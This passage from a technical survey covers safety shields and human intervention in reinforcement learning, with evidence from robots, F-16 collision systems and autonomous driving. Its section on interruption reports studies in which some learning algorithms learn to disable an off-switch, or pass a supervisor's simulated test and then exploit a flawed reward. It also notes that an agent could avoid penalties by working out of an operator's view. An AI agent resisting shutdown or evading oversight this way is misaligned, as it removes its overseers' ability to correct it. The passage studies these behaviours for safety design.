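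None of these rules accounts for which safe action leads to more reward later. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, add that a shield which intervenes only at the last moment can make a robot oscillate at the edge of the safe region or get stuck there. Their shield checks the policy's plan several steps ahead. If the plan would become unsafe, the shield simulates what would happen with shielding active, updates a temporary copy of the action values, and uses those values to choose an action. In grid worlds, even a short look-ahead was sometimes enough to find the best path.

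The method is meant for policies that are trained without a shield and given one only at deployment. According to Jin and colleagues, such a policy acts suboptimally because the shielded environment differs from the one it was trained in. For example, a drone that learned to fly through a narrow gap may keep trying to enter it even though the shield blocks it each time and a detour is available. Training with the shield avoids this but makes the policy more dependent on the shield.

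### Training experiments with shields

In most published experiments, agents with shields learned at least as fast as agents without them. Alshiekh and colleagues carried out the first four experiments in this table, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports the fifth, and Pranger and Könighofer carried out the last two:

| Task | Without a shield | With a shield |
|---|---|---|
| Robot visits regions of a grid in order | Violations, and usually slower learning | No violations |
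| Car drives around a block | Still crashed at the end of training | Learned faster and never crashed |
| Seaquest | Similar score | No violations of the two safety rules |
| Water tank | Reached the best policy | Reached it much sooner |
| Drone delivers a package while another tries to hit it | Eventually reached a similar reward | Learned in a fraction of the time, without collisions |
| Agent crosses slippery ground beside lava | Reasonable reward, but kept falling in | High reward early, with few falls |
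| Agent reaches a goal while avoiding a pursuer | Never learned to avoid capture | Quickly learned to reach the goal |

The faster learning comes partly from preventing crashes, which end an attempt before the agent has found any reward. Carr, Jansen and colleagues measured this in a grid world with obstacles in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. An agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps. With a shield, the random agent couldn't crash and reached the goal after about 47 steps, so it found the reward before it had learned anything.

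The shield helped much less in another of the six tasks, where the agent had to reach a goal while evading a robot. An agent moving at random reached the goal in about 1% of episodes without the shield and 8% with it. The shield rarely restricted the agent there, and many of the moves it blocked were very unlikely to lead to a collision. A shield also doesn't guide the agent towards the goal, so an agent that has to find a distant reward by chance may still need many attempts.

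Carr and colleagues also tried rewarding progress towards the goal. This sped up early learning but could reduce final performance, and it seemed to encourage unshielded agents to take risks. Giving the agent a list of the states it might be in also helped, though less than a shield did.

A shield can slow learning by keeping the agent away from useful experience. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that visiting unsafe states can help an agent to generalise, and that a restrictive shield may prevent it from finding the best policy. In the article's demonstration with wind, however, the drone learned faster and earned more reward with a risk threshold of 0.03 or 0.05 than with no shield or a threshold of 0. Without a shield, it spent part of its training on routes that were too dangerous. With a threshold of 0, it had to fly around the building, so its final reward was lower however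 well it learned.

The design of a post-shield also affects learning. In the larger grid world of Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent found the best path only when it could submit a ranked list of three actions and received no penalty for unsafe ones. With a single proposal or with penalties, it settled on a longer path. In theory, all these versions should eventually find the best path, so the difference probably comes from how well each explored in the time available. The longer list also allowed more updates, up to four action values per step.

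Krasowski and colleagues found that penalties had the opposite effect. They compared three ways of preventing unsafe actions: replacing them, moving them to the nearest safe action, and offering only safe actions. The comparison used five learning algorithms and two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor. All three methods prevented violations. Replacement performed best on average, and adding a penalty whenever the shield intervened improved the results further. Neither finding is certain to hold for a new task, so a designer has to test the penalty.

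Researchers who develop shields ran all these experiments in simulation, many of them in small grid worlds with accurate models. Some results are averages of only five training runs. The experiments show that blocking unsafe actions needn't slow learning, but a robot with an inaccurate model could well do worse.

### Removing the shield after training

Carr and colleagues tested directly whether agents come to depend on a shield. They trained agents for 5,000 episodes, and in two of the set-ups they began to remove the shield after the first 1,000. One agent lost it all at once. For the other, the shield was active with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. Each episode could contain at most one violation, and the counts are averages over the six tasks:

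| Set-up | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The agent that suddenly lost its shield had no violations in the first 1,000 episodes, so all 1,867 of its violations came in the other 4,000, with a violation in nearly half of those episodes. It had learned where the reward was, but not which actions the shield had been blocking.

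Gradual removal worked far better. The agent occasionally got an unsafe action past the shield and received the negative reward for it, while the shield still stopped most of its other mistakes. The agent could therefore learn to avoid unsafe actions before the shield was completely removed.

But this method requires some actual violations. Having 27 crashes is harmless in a simulation but would be unacceptable with a real car. Carr and colleagues suggest removing a shield when it is overly cautious and a violation would be unfortunate rather than dangerous. The five violations that remained after training are another reason to keep the shield wherever even one violation would be serious.

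### How algorithms respond to interruption

A person who stops an agent also replaces its action, which raises the same questions about credit. The added danger is that an agent can avoid a person in ways it usually can't avoid a shield. *New paper: "Safely interruptible agents"* (2016), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an agent that loses reward whenever an operator presses a red button. In the long run, the agent may learn to disable the button.

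Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong call an agent "safely interruptible" if it learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. They prove that Q-learning already has this property and that Sarsa, a similar algorithm, needs only a small change. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the analysis to any rule that changes a policy's actions. They add to the usual decision process a function that gives the probability of each executed action, given the state and the policy. The function can describe a shield, a human supervisor or a damaged motor.

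Suppose a robot earns 10 points for reaching its goal, but a supervisor stops it for good at a checkpoint on half its trips. At the start, the robot can disable its off-switch, but loses 1 point for doing so.

- Q-learning credits the executed action. When the supervisor stops the robot, the update changes the value of "stop" at the checkpoint and leaves the value of "continue" at 10. The algorithm uses the higher of the two, so leaving the switch alone appears to be worth 10 and disabling it 9. The robot leaves it alone.
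- Sarsa uses the value of the next action instead of the maximum. If this is the action that the policy would have chosen, the result is the same as for Q-learning. Langlois and Everitt call this version virtual Sarsa.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that was executed. The checkpoint is then worth the average of 10 and 0, which is 5, so the robot disables the switch.
- Evolution strategies try out variations of the whole policy and keep those with the highest total reward. A policy that leaves the switch alone earns 5 on average and one that disables it earns 9, so the second kind survives.

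Whether an algorithm ignores interruptions depends on whether its estimate of future reward includes them. Researchers had suspected that it depended on whether the algorithm was off-policy or on-policy, but Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores interruptions.

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms in three small environments. The first had an off-switch. In the second, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions were random. The third had a flawed reward that the agent could exploit, either in a simulation for 1 point or in reality for 3. Doing the real task properly earned 2 points. If the agent chose reality, a supervisor first simulated its policy, and aborted the real task with a 3-point penalty if the simulated agent exploited the flaw.

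| Algorithm | Disables the off-switch | Drinks the whisky | With the flawed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Tries to exploit it in reality, and the supervisor aborts |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Tries to exploit it in reality, and the supervisor aborts |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Exploits it in the simulation, where nobody intervenes |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Behaves well when simulated, then exploits it in reality |

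The algorithms that leave the off-switch alone also fail to avoid the whisky, because they ignore every change to their actions, including harmful ones. In the last environment, evolution strategies earned the most reward with a policy that passed the supervisor's test and misbehaved afterwards. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low reward, because their repeated attempts show the supervisor that something is wrong with the reward function.

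Repeated attempts at a blocked action are therefore not always a bad sign. A policy may keep proposing the action because its algorithm ignores the check, which also gives it no incentive to get around the check. A policy that stops proposing the action may have learned to behave safely, or it may have learned when the check doesn't work.

Which of these is possible depends on how the algorithm assigns credit. If Q-learning receives only its proposed action and the resulting reward, it treats interruptions as part of the environment and learns to avoid them like any other loss. Langlois and Everitt suggest using this deliberately for the whisky. Penalising blocked proposals, as Saunders and colleagues and Abel and colleagues do, has the same effect. In a grid with lava pits, an agent can escape the penalty only by staying out of the lava, but a warehouse robot might also escape it by working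 out of view of the operator's camera.

The result for Q-learning holds only if the agent carries out every action in every state infinitely often, a condition that an effective check violates. If a supervisor interrupts half the trips, the agent can still learn from the rest. But if a shield always blocks "east", the agent never carries out that action, so the value of "east" stays arbitrary, as it did at the junction.

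### Interventions as training data

A person who takes over from a policy also demonstrates a better action. Driving researchers use these demonstrations because ordinary recordings of good driving contain few examples of recovering from a mistake. A policy that imitates such recordings can drift into situations they don't cover, where its errors grow. Takeovers provide demonstrations in the situations that the policy's own actions lead to.

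In *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) store both the person's action and the one the policy proposed. They train the value of the person's action towards +1 and that of the rejected action towards −1. For the steps before a takeover, the target is the discounted value of the next action, with no task reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, and leaving out a term that encourages exploration, an action that leads straight to a rejected one gets a target of −0.9, and the action before that gets −0.81. The policy can therefore learn to avoid the actions that lead to a dangerous situation as well as the last wrong move.

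This resembles the option of penalising the proposal and crediting the executed action, except that the person's judgement replaces the reward. Nobody has to write a reward function for good driving, but the policy also learns the person's habits. Li and colleagues give the example of a driver who takes over to stay behind a slow vehicle when overtaking would be better, which teaches the policy that overtaking is wrong. Their method therefore trains another policy from reward in a second stage, and the program switches between the two policies according to its confidence in each. They report that the combination drove more safely and efficiently than policies trained with conventional methods.

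An unskilled supervisor limits the policy even more. In Xue, An and Yan's driving study, every policy supervised by an inexperienced student failed most of its test drives. A shield also limits the final policy, but only by removing actions. Unlike a person's demonstrations, it doesn't teach the policy to prefer one safe action over another.

The guarantee for learning from interventions also depends on the person. Li and colleagues cite an upper bound on the expected cumulative probability of failure while the person supervises:

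(1 / (1 − γ)) · (ε + κ + γε²K′ / (1 − γ)).

Here ε is the probability that the person's own action is unsafe, κ is the probability that the person fails to intervene when the policy's action is unsafe, and K′ measures how much freedom the person gives the policy. With γ = 0.99, the first factor is 100, so the bound can be below 1 only if ε and κ add up to less than 1%. People who approved software agents' actions missed far more than that, even with the best display. Drivers may do better, but the bound is informative only if they miss almost nothing.

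Supervising a learning car for hours is also tiring. In *Human as AI Mentor*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) penalise takeovers so that the policy learns to need fewer of them. They report that their method learned from less experience than conventional reinforcement learning and drove more safely. However, the policy avoids the penalty whenever the person doesn't intervene, whether because it drove safely or because the person didn't notice a mistake. The number of takeovers alone can't distinguish the two.

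## Evidence from robots and aircraft

Most of the training experiments above took place in simulation, where the shield's model was often exact. A physical machine has worn joints, delayed sensor readings and loads that nobody modelled, so a hardware trial tests the shield's model as well as its check.

### Robots

*CarryOn* (2026) describes a robot that learned to move a carrot from one place to another without obstacles. When the researchers added an obstacle, the robot completed the task without touching it in 0 of 20 runs. With a shield, it did so in all 20. The policy had no training with obstacles, so the improvement came from the shield. By the formula used earlier for human approvers, 20 successes in 20 runs imply a failure rate below about 14%. That is encouraging for this task but far too weak for work beside people.

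The simulated tests in the same study were harder. A policy with extra safety training still caused violations in 52.6% of episodes. With two other policies, the shield cut the share of episodes with a violation to 17.2% and 26.1%, compared with 42.0% and 44.8% for an earlier safety method. But the robot finished its task without a violation in only 14.8% and 13.9% of episodes, because a shield that stops a robot from knocking things over doesn't make a weak policy better at the task.

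*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* describes a program that learns on a real cart-pole, a cart that moves back and forth to balance a pole. The program mixes the actions of a performance policy and a safety policy, and learns how much weight to give the safety policy. In the cart-pole task, this weight stayed small most of the time and rose mainly when the safety margin fell below about 0.3. A quadrotor needed more frequent and stronger interventions because small errors in several of its 12 state variables can together use up the safety margin. Because a falling pole is harmless, the cart-pole is a sensible first test but provides only weak evidence about dangerous machines.

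In *UniIntervene++*, people also intervened while a real robot arm learned, but the study measured how well the arm learned its tasks, not how many accidents the person prevented. Like the trial in which people helped the Spot robot, it is evidence that human intervention can teach a robot or get it moving again, but it hardly tests whether intervention makes the robot safer.

### Few hardware trials of temporal-logic shields

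None of these checks came from a temporal-logic specification. The *CarryOn* shield uses geometric checks, and the cart-pole program uses a learned safety margin. Shields computed from temporal logic have mostly run in simulation, so there is little hardware evidence for them. *Follow the STARs* tested its shield on 383 grid-world problems, Pranger and Könighofer also used grid worlds, and Yüksel and colleagues, who enforce temporal logic through barrier functions, report only simulations. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the applications to robotics and autonomous driving as first steps.

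Barrier functions have a longer record on physical machines. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) cites successful uses on drones, four-legged robots and hopping robots, some of which relied on models that treat the robot as little more than a moving point. In the paper's own outdoor tests, a person flew a quadrotor toward a virtual fence at over 100 km/h, and the barrier-function filter stopped it before it crossed.

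The number of states probably explains much of the difference. Dividing the range of each joint in a seven-joint arm into 100 positions gives 100⁷ = 10¹⁴ combinations, before counting speeds or obstacles. That is far more than the billions of states that shield computations can handle, whereas a barrier function doesn't have to list each state.

Many hardware trials also enforce a rule of the simplest temporal form, G ¬contact or G(altitude > floor), which doesn't need an automaton. Rules about order and timing, such as the water tank's three-second rule, do need one and have had the least physical testing.

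### The activation rule of the F-16's ground collision system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 from its pilot when the jet is about to hit the ground. It has the longest record of any automatic check that overrides its operator. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that the system contains no machine learning. It is still relevant because such a check has the same job whether the commands come from a pilot or a learned policy.

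Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns, become disoriented, or concentrate too long on a target. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, so the system has to fly the recovery itself.

Mark Skoog, who managed the project at NASA, describes the steps in a presentation (Skoog, *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*). The computer collects the terrain heights ahead from a digital map and keeps the highest point at each distance. It then predicts the path the jet would take if the recovery started now, with a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5-g pull and a climb. The computer starts the recovery when that path, with an allowance for errors, would only just clear the terrain. This resembles reachability analysis,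 except that the computer predicts a single escape manoeuvre instead of every state the jet could reach.

A simplified calculation shows why the timing depends so much on speed and dive angle. Let V be the speed, θ the dive angle and t the time needed to roll upright. Gravity uses up about 1 g of the 5-g pull, which leaves an acceleration a of about 39 m/s². The height lost is then roughly

V · t · sin θ + V² · (1 − cos θ) / a.

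At 200 m/s in a 30° dive, with one second for the roll, the jet loses about 237 metres: 100 during the roll and 137 during the pull-up. In a 60° dive it loses about 690 metres. Doubling the speed doubles the height lost in the roll and quadruples the height lost in the pull-up. A fixed minimum altitude would therefore be either too low for steep dives or too high to allow ordinary low flying.

### Putting interference ahead of protection

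Skoog lists the design criteria in descending order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot's mission, and prevent collisions. The system acts only if doing so is reasonably certain not to make matters worse, and it acts at the last instant, later than a human pilot would.

When in doubt, a formal shield blocks the action, whereas Auto GCAS leaves the pilot alone. Pilots are usually right to fly low, and if the system interrupted them often, they might soon switch it off and lose its protection.

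*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists requirements that follow from the first two criteria. The recovery must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, at a very high angle of attack, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. Each exception prevents harmful or unwanted activations but may also keep the recovery from activating when it is needed.

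The pilot must also be able to interrupt a recovery, though this was a difficult decision. In an account quoted by NLR, a Dutch aerospace research centre, the test team first let the pilot override the system at any time. Skoog recalls that the team changed its mind about this after even a slight input in the wrong direction sent the jet below its minimum altitude. Lockheed Martin says the version in service does have an override.

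The testers flew dives at real mountains and measured each run by the available reaction time, which is how much longer the recovery could be delayed and still clear the ground. The first runs left at least 4 seconds, and later runs left 3, 2 and as little as 1.5. The crew watched the ground, and a control room called for an abort if the recovery did not start in time. By 2009, an experimental F-16 had made over 2,500 automatic recoveries with more than 40 evaluation pilots, and the system had saved that aircraft from an accidental crash in 1995.

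### The record of saves

The US Air Force began installing Auto GCAS on its F-16s in late 2014. By July 2020, the Air Force Research Laboratory had counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved. Lockheed Martin now counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The head of its Israeli branch repeated those figures in December 2026 when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The total has risen by only two aircraft and two pilots since July 2020, perhaps because fewer pilots needed saving or because nobody has updated the count.

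In one incident, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn and the jet dived. The instructor was telling the student by radio to pull up when the automatic recovery system took over at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, according to Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site. A jet falling straight down at that speed would cover 8,760 feet in about eight seconds. The instructor had noticed the danger in time and knew what to do, but could not control the student's jet. The student woke up during the recovery and pulled harder.

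Proving that a check prevented an accident is usually hard, but the evidence here is good because an unconscious pilot in a dive has little chance of recovering without help. Popular Science describes two more such cases, both over Nevada in 2020. Still, a list of saves leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, but 12 saves can't confirm such a precise figure.

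A version for light aircraft shows how much the low rate of false blocks depends on tuning. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system prevented a crash in 98.5% of more than 60,000 simulated situations. When run on recordings of over 8,000 real flights, however, it would have taken control unnecessarily at least once in more than 30% of them, especially around airports. Practice landings were one cause, and errors in the recorded altitude may have added some false activations. Pilots would surely switch off a system that needlessly took control on about every third flight, however good its protection.

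### Learned policies on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified so that experimental software can fly it. Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning in simulation began flying it in December 2022, and in September 2023 they flew mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes an officer in charge of the programme who spoke of "billions" of simulated runs.

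Two checks helped keep these policies from crashing the jet. The first was a set of automatic "safety trips", which engineers had proved in the late 1990s. According to The Air Current, they monitor more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches one, the trip disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the jet and gives control to a safety pilot. This is close to the Simplex design, except that the final backup is a person. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, found the moment after a trip disconcerting because things still seem to be going wrong before they slowly improve.

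The second check was the safety pilot, who could disconnect the software at any time. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that no pilot had to do so during the dogfights. He does not say how often the automatic trips activated, so it is unclear whether the policies flew safely by themselves or the trips caught their mistakes before the pilot had to intervene.

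The small number of flights also limits what the clean record can prove. Kohler mentions 21 test flights, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that all 21 took place before the dogfights began. Even 21 dogfight flights without an intervention would show only that the rate of needed interventions is below about 13% per flight.

The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed and they were on a collision course, they were 1.1 seconds from impact, less than half the average take-over time for drivers of automated cars. Test pilots are better trained and were expecting trouble, but a person still can't be relied on to notice a wrong turn and correct it in about a second. The test team reduced this risk by flying defensive manoeuvres before attempting nose-to-nose passes.

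Because the trips treated the policy as a black box, the engineers could change the policies quickly while the trips stayed the same throughout. The engineers made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software during the 21 flights, and AFRL reports that they could swap one algorithm for another in minutes. Gray said every test counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

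In May 2024, the Secretary of the Air Force flew in the X-62A while the software manoeuvred against a simulated threat. FlightGlobal reported that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls. In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that another policy trained in simulation had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres in the jet, again with test pilots aboard who could disconnect it, according to The Aviationist (2026). *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by August, software had used infrared sensor data to guide the jet towards a real T-38 training aircraft.

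The Air Force is also extending the idea to other F-16s. The first one with a new autonomy kit flew in July 2026. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) describes the tests as "human-on-the-loop". Safety pilots are still aboard nearly four years after the first flights.

### A barrier-function filter on the same jet

A safety trip ends the experiment, which is a nuisance if the policy is supposed to fly close to a limit. In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested a smoother check on the X-62A, called Guardrails. It mixes the pilot's command with that of a fallback manoeuvre, a level 180° turn:

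u = (1 − λ) · u_pilot + λ · u_fallback, with λ = e^(−βh).

Here h is a safety margin and β is a positive constant. To find h, the computer simulates the fallback turn from the jet's current state and takes the smallest margin to any limit during the turn. Far from every limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. At the edge of the safe region, h is 0 and λ is 1, so only the fallback acts. The fallback is safe from there, so the jet can't leave the region as long as it moves as the model predicts.

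If the pilot rolls towards a forbidden area at 30° per second while the fallback rolls away at 10° per second, then with λ = 0.75 the combined roll rate is 0.25 · 30 − 0.75 · 10 = 0, and the jet holds its bank angle. Unlike the usual barrier-function filter, this method needs no optimization, so it takes little computation even for an aircraft with many state variables.

The researchers tested 14 scenarios in five flights and told the pilot to try to break the limits. The filter kept the jet out of the forbidden area and between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. Dropping below 18,700 feet would have harmed nobody, so the pilot could seriously try to do it. One ten-minute scenario included repeated attempts to break the limits.

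Singletary and colleagues are open about what went less well, and each problem has a recognisable cause:

- The forces on the pilot exceeded the 4-g limit by fractions of a g. The model assumed a simple delay between command and response, and the real jet's response is more complicated.
- Near the altitude limits, the jet bounced gently up and down. As the pilot pushed down, λ rose and the jet climbed, which lowered λ and let the pilot push down again. A stronger filter would reduce this but leave the pilot less control.
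- Near the floor, the filter began to act earlier than necessary, which is a mild form of false block.
- In some tests the jet lost speed rapidly. The model left out changes in airspeed and no rule limited them, so this was a specification gap.

Guardrails can supervise an AI pilot in principle, but it supervised a person in all 14 scenarios. A learned policy might well find weaknesses in the filter that a test pilot doesn't think of, especially if the policy keeps training with the filter in place.

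### Speed, physical models and fallbacks

Only one of the four checks that flew actually supervised a learned policy:

| Check | Whose actions | What the model must get right | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | A pilot's | Terrain, position and the jet's recovery path | Roll upright and pull up |
| X-62A safety trips | A learned policy's | The limits of safe flight | Stabilise the jet, then hand over to a pilot |
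| Guardrails on the X-62A | A pilot's | The jet's response to roll and pull commands | A level turn |
| Guardrails on a quadrotor | A pilot's | How the quadrotor brakes | Stop in the air |

The automatic checks still worked at high speed, but the safety pilot was less useful because only a computer can predict a recovery path many times a second. The pilot was most useful after the automatic check had stabilised the jet, when there was time to look around and fly home.

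All four checks also had a fallback that engineers could specify before the flight. Auto GCAS pulls the aircraft up, which is almost always safe because the air above a low-flying fighter is usually empty. It must not act in some situations, including under a tanker aircraft, where pulling up is unsafe, and on the final approach to a runway, where pulling up would prevent the landing.

The physical models were good because engineers have studied the F-16 for decades and terrain doesn't move. Collisions between aircraft are harder to prevent because each jet needs reliable information about where the others are as they move. AFRL and its partners built a system that also protects against these collisions, and by 2017 its algorithms had done well in flight tests. But ahead of tests planned for 2022, AFRL reported that no suitable encrypted data link existed for sharing the jets' positions.

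A robot that works among people has a harder version of the same problem. A person's hand doesn't transmit its position, so the robot must find it with cameras and guess where it will go next. The robot usually moves slowly enough to stop in time, and stopping is a good fallback for many tasks. But stopping is a poor fallback if a robot arm is already pressing on someone, or if a two-legged robot is halfway through a step.

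## Evidence from autonomous driving

An automated car faces the same difficulty as a robot among people, but at much higher speed, and it can't always stop safely in a junction. Formal traffic rules for these cars are supported by proofs and simulated tests. The evidence from public roads is mostly incidents, which involve whole vehicles and the people who supervise or advise them.

### A safe following distance

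No check can guarantee that a car will never be in a crash. A car surrounded by others can't prevent one of them from steering into it, and the only sure way to avoid being surrounded is not to drive. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) therefore sets a weaker goal. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), requires that the car never cause a crash and that it allow for reasonable mistakes by others. The three researchers work at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.

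Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns the legal duty of reasonable care into formulas, starting from five rules. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way. It must take care where it can't see far, and it must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

The first rule leads to a minimum gap between two cars in the same lane. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still accelerating. Let v be the rear car's speed, w the front car's speed and ρ the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates at up to a during ρ, then brakes at b or more. The front car brakes at up to B, which is larger than b.

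- During the response time, the rear car covers vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ.
- While braking, it covers another (v + aρ)² / (2b).
- The front car covers w² / (2B) before it stops.

The gap must be at least the difference between what the rear car covers and what the front car covers:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2B).

If the result is negative, any gap is sufficient. Comparing the cars' positions after both have stopped is enough, because after their speeds become equal, the front car is always the slower one and the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped.

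Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, and the rear car may accelerate at 3 m/s². The rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at up to 8 m/s². Then

d = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43.2 metres.

When the gap falls below d, the rear car may take up to the response time to react, and must then brake at b or more until the gap is safe again. If it stops while the gap is still too small, it must not start moving. The proof that this prevents collisions is by induction, as it is for a shield. The car starts with a safe gap, and each time the gap becomes unsafe, this response restores it or stops the car before a collision. RSS doesn't depend on how the car chooses its actions, so a learned policy may accelerate and brake freely within these limits.

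The calculation also stays simple in traffic because the car computes an acceleration limit for each other vehicle separately and obeys the strictest one. The following-distance rule sets only upper limits on acceleration, so it can't produce the dead ends that Corsi and colleagues had to remove when they combined shields. If the rule also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, a car between two others might have to brake and accelerate at once.

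The guarantee depends on the numbers. In this table, each row changes one assumption of the example:

| Changed assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 43.2 m |
| The rear car takes 1 second to respond | 62.6 m |
| The rear car brakes at only 3 m/s², as it might on a wet road | 62.4 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 48.2 m |
| The front car can stop instantly | 68.2 m |

If the rear car keeps a gap of 43.2 metres and the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car could hit it at about 6 m/s. Assuming the hardest imaginable braking would prevent this but reduce how many cars the road can carry. A lane of 5-metre cars travelling at 20 m/s carries about 1,500 cars an hour with gaps of 43.2 metres, and about 980 with the 68.2-metre gaps that this assumption requires. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the braking assumptions, since these determine what drivers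 may expect of each other.

The following-distance proof also assumes that the gap was safe to begin with. If another car cuts in 20 metres ahead, the rear car has to brake, but it may still collide however well it responds. Under RSS, the other driver would be at fault, but the rear car's passengers could still be hurt.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that no collisions occur in the model in the direction of travel, and carries the proof over to the code compiled from the model. The proof does not cover sideways movement, including cutting in.

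### Proof and mileage

The usual alternative to a proof is to drive a long way and count the crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate for human drivers at one fatal crash per million hours, which is 30 million miles at 30 miles an hour. Covering that distance without a fatal crash would not firmly establish that a car is safer than a human driver, because a car exactly as dangerous as one would have about a 37% chance of doing the same. By the formula used earlier for human approvers, 95% confidence requires 90 million miles without a fatal crash.

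In 2017 such distances seemed out of reach for most companies. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that robotaxis from Alphabet's Waymo were driving over four million miles a week by February 2026. At that rate, 90 million miles takes about five months. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted automated cars to be a thousand times safer than human drivers, and the same fleet would need more than 140 years to drive even their minimum of 30 billion miles for that target.

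They add that any change to the planning software restarts the count, because the new version may fail in ways the old one didn't. A check whose proof holds for any planner doesn't have this problem, but it still needs road tests of the proof's assumptions, such as the car's ability to detect the vehicle ahead and the strength of its brakes.

### Correcting a planned path

Most traffic laws concern more than distance. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *REDriver*, enforce a set of Chinese traffic laws written in signal temporal logic, the timed logic introduced earlier. Their program works with Apollo, an open-source driving system in which one module plans a path several seconds ahead and another turns it into steering and braking. REDriver sits between the two and treats both as black boxes:

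1. It combines the planned path with Apollo's predictions about traffic and signals.
2. It calculates a robustness value, which is positive if the plan obeys the rule and falls towards zero as the plan gets closer to breaking it. If the speed limit is 90 km/h and the plan reaches 85, the robustness is 5.
3. If the value is below a threshold, the program finds the first moment at which this happens and works out which variable, such as speed or position, would raise the value most.
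4. It changes that variable and sends the corrected path on.

In one example, the plan puts the car 8.15 metres before the stop line after six seconds and past it after eight, when the light will be red. With a threshold of 10, REDriver moves the planned six-second position back by 7.7 metres.

Sun and colleagues tested the program in a simulator at three junctions where Apollo was known to break the traffic-light law. The table gives the number of runs out of 100 that obeyed the law, without REDriver and with it at four thresholds:

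| Junction | Apollo alone | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 73 | 98 | 99 | 80 |
| Single-direction | 18 | 26 | 91 | 96 | 35 |
| T-junction | 45 | 41 | 55 | 42 | 43 |

With a threshold of 0, REDriver often acted too late. At 1.0 it acted far too often, because many lawful plans have a robustness of exactly 1. At the single-direction junction, raising the threshold from 0.9 to 1.0 increased the share of plans REDriver changed from under 4% to 43%. Other adjustable checks involve the same trade-off between missed and false blocks. The best threshold also differs between junctions, and in real driving the best one for the next junction wouldn't be known in advance.

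The two large improvements came at junctions where Apollo broke the law mainly by hesitating at a green light. REDriver made it drive on, so these improvements have less to do with danger than they appear to. At the T-junction, heavy traffic sometimes triggered Apollo's stop command, which overrides the planned path, so REDriver's corrections had no effect. That priority seems right, since the stop command exists to prevent crashes.

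REDriver also guarantees less than a shield does. It doesn't compute a winning region. Sun and colleagues prove that each correction raises the robustness value, but a higher value doesn't guarantee that the corrected plan is lawful or that the car can physically follow it. They also assume accurate sensor data. REDriver is fast enough for a car, however, averaging under 2.5 milliseconds per check, with a maximum of under 12.

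The formulas also have gaps. The law prohibits passing a red light. The formula that Sun and colleagues print requires a car within 2 metres of the stop line that isn't turning right to slow to below 0.5 m/s within 3 seconds. They added these numbers because the law is too vague to compute with. A car that reaches that 2-metre zone at 10 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s² satisfies the formula by stopping after 2.5 seconds, but it runs the red light and ends up more than 10 metres past the line.

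### Conflicting priorities in Waymo's software

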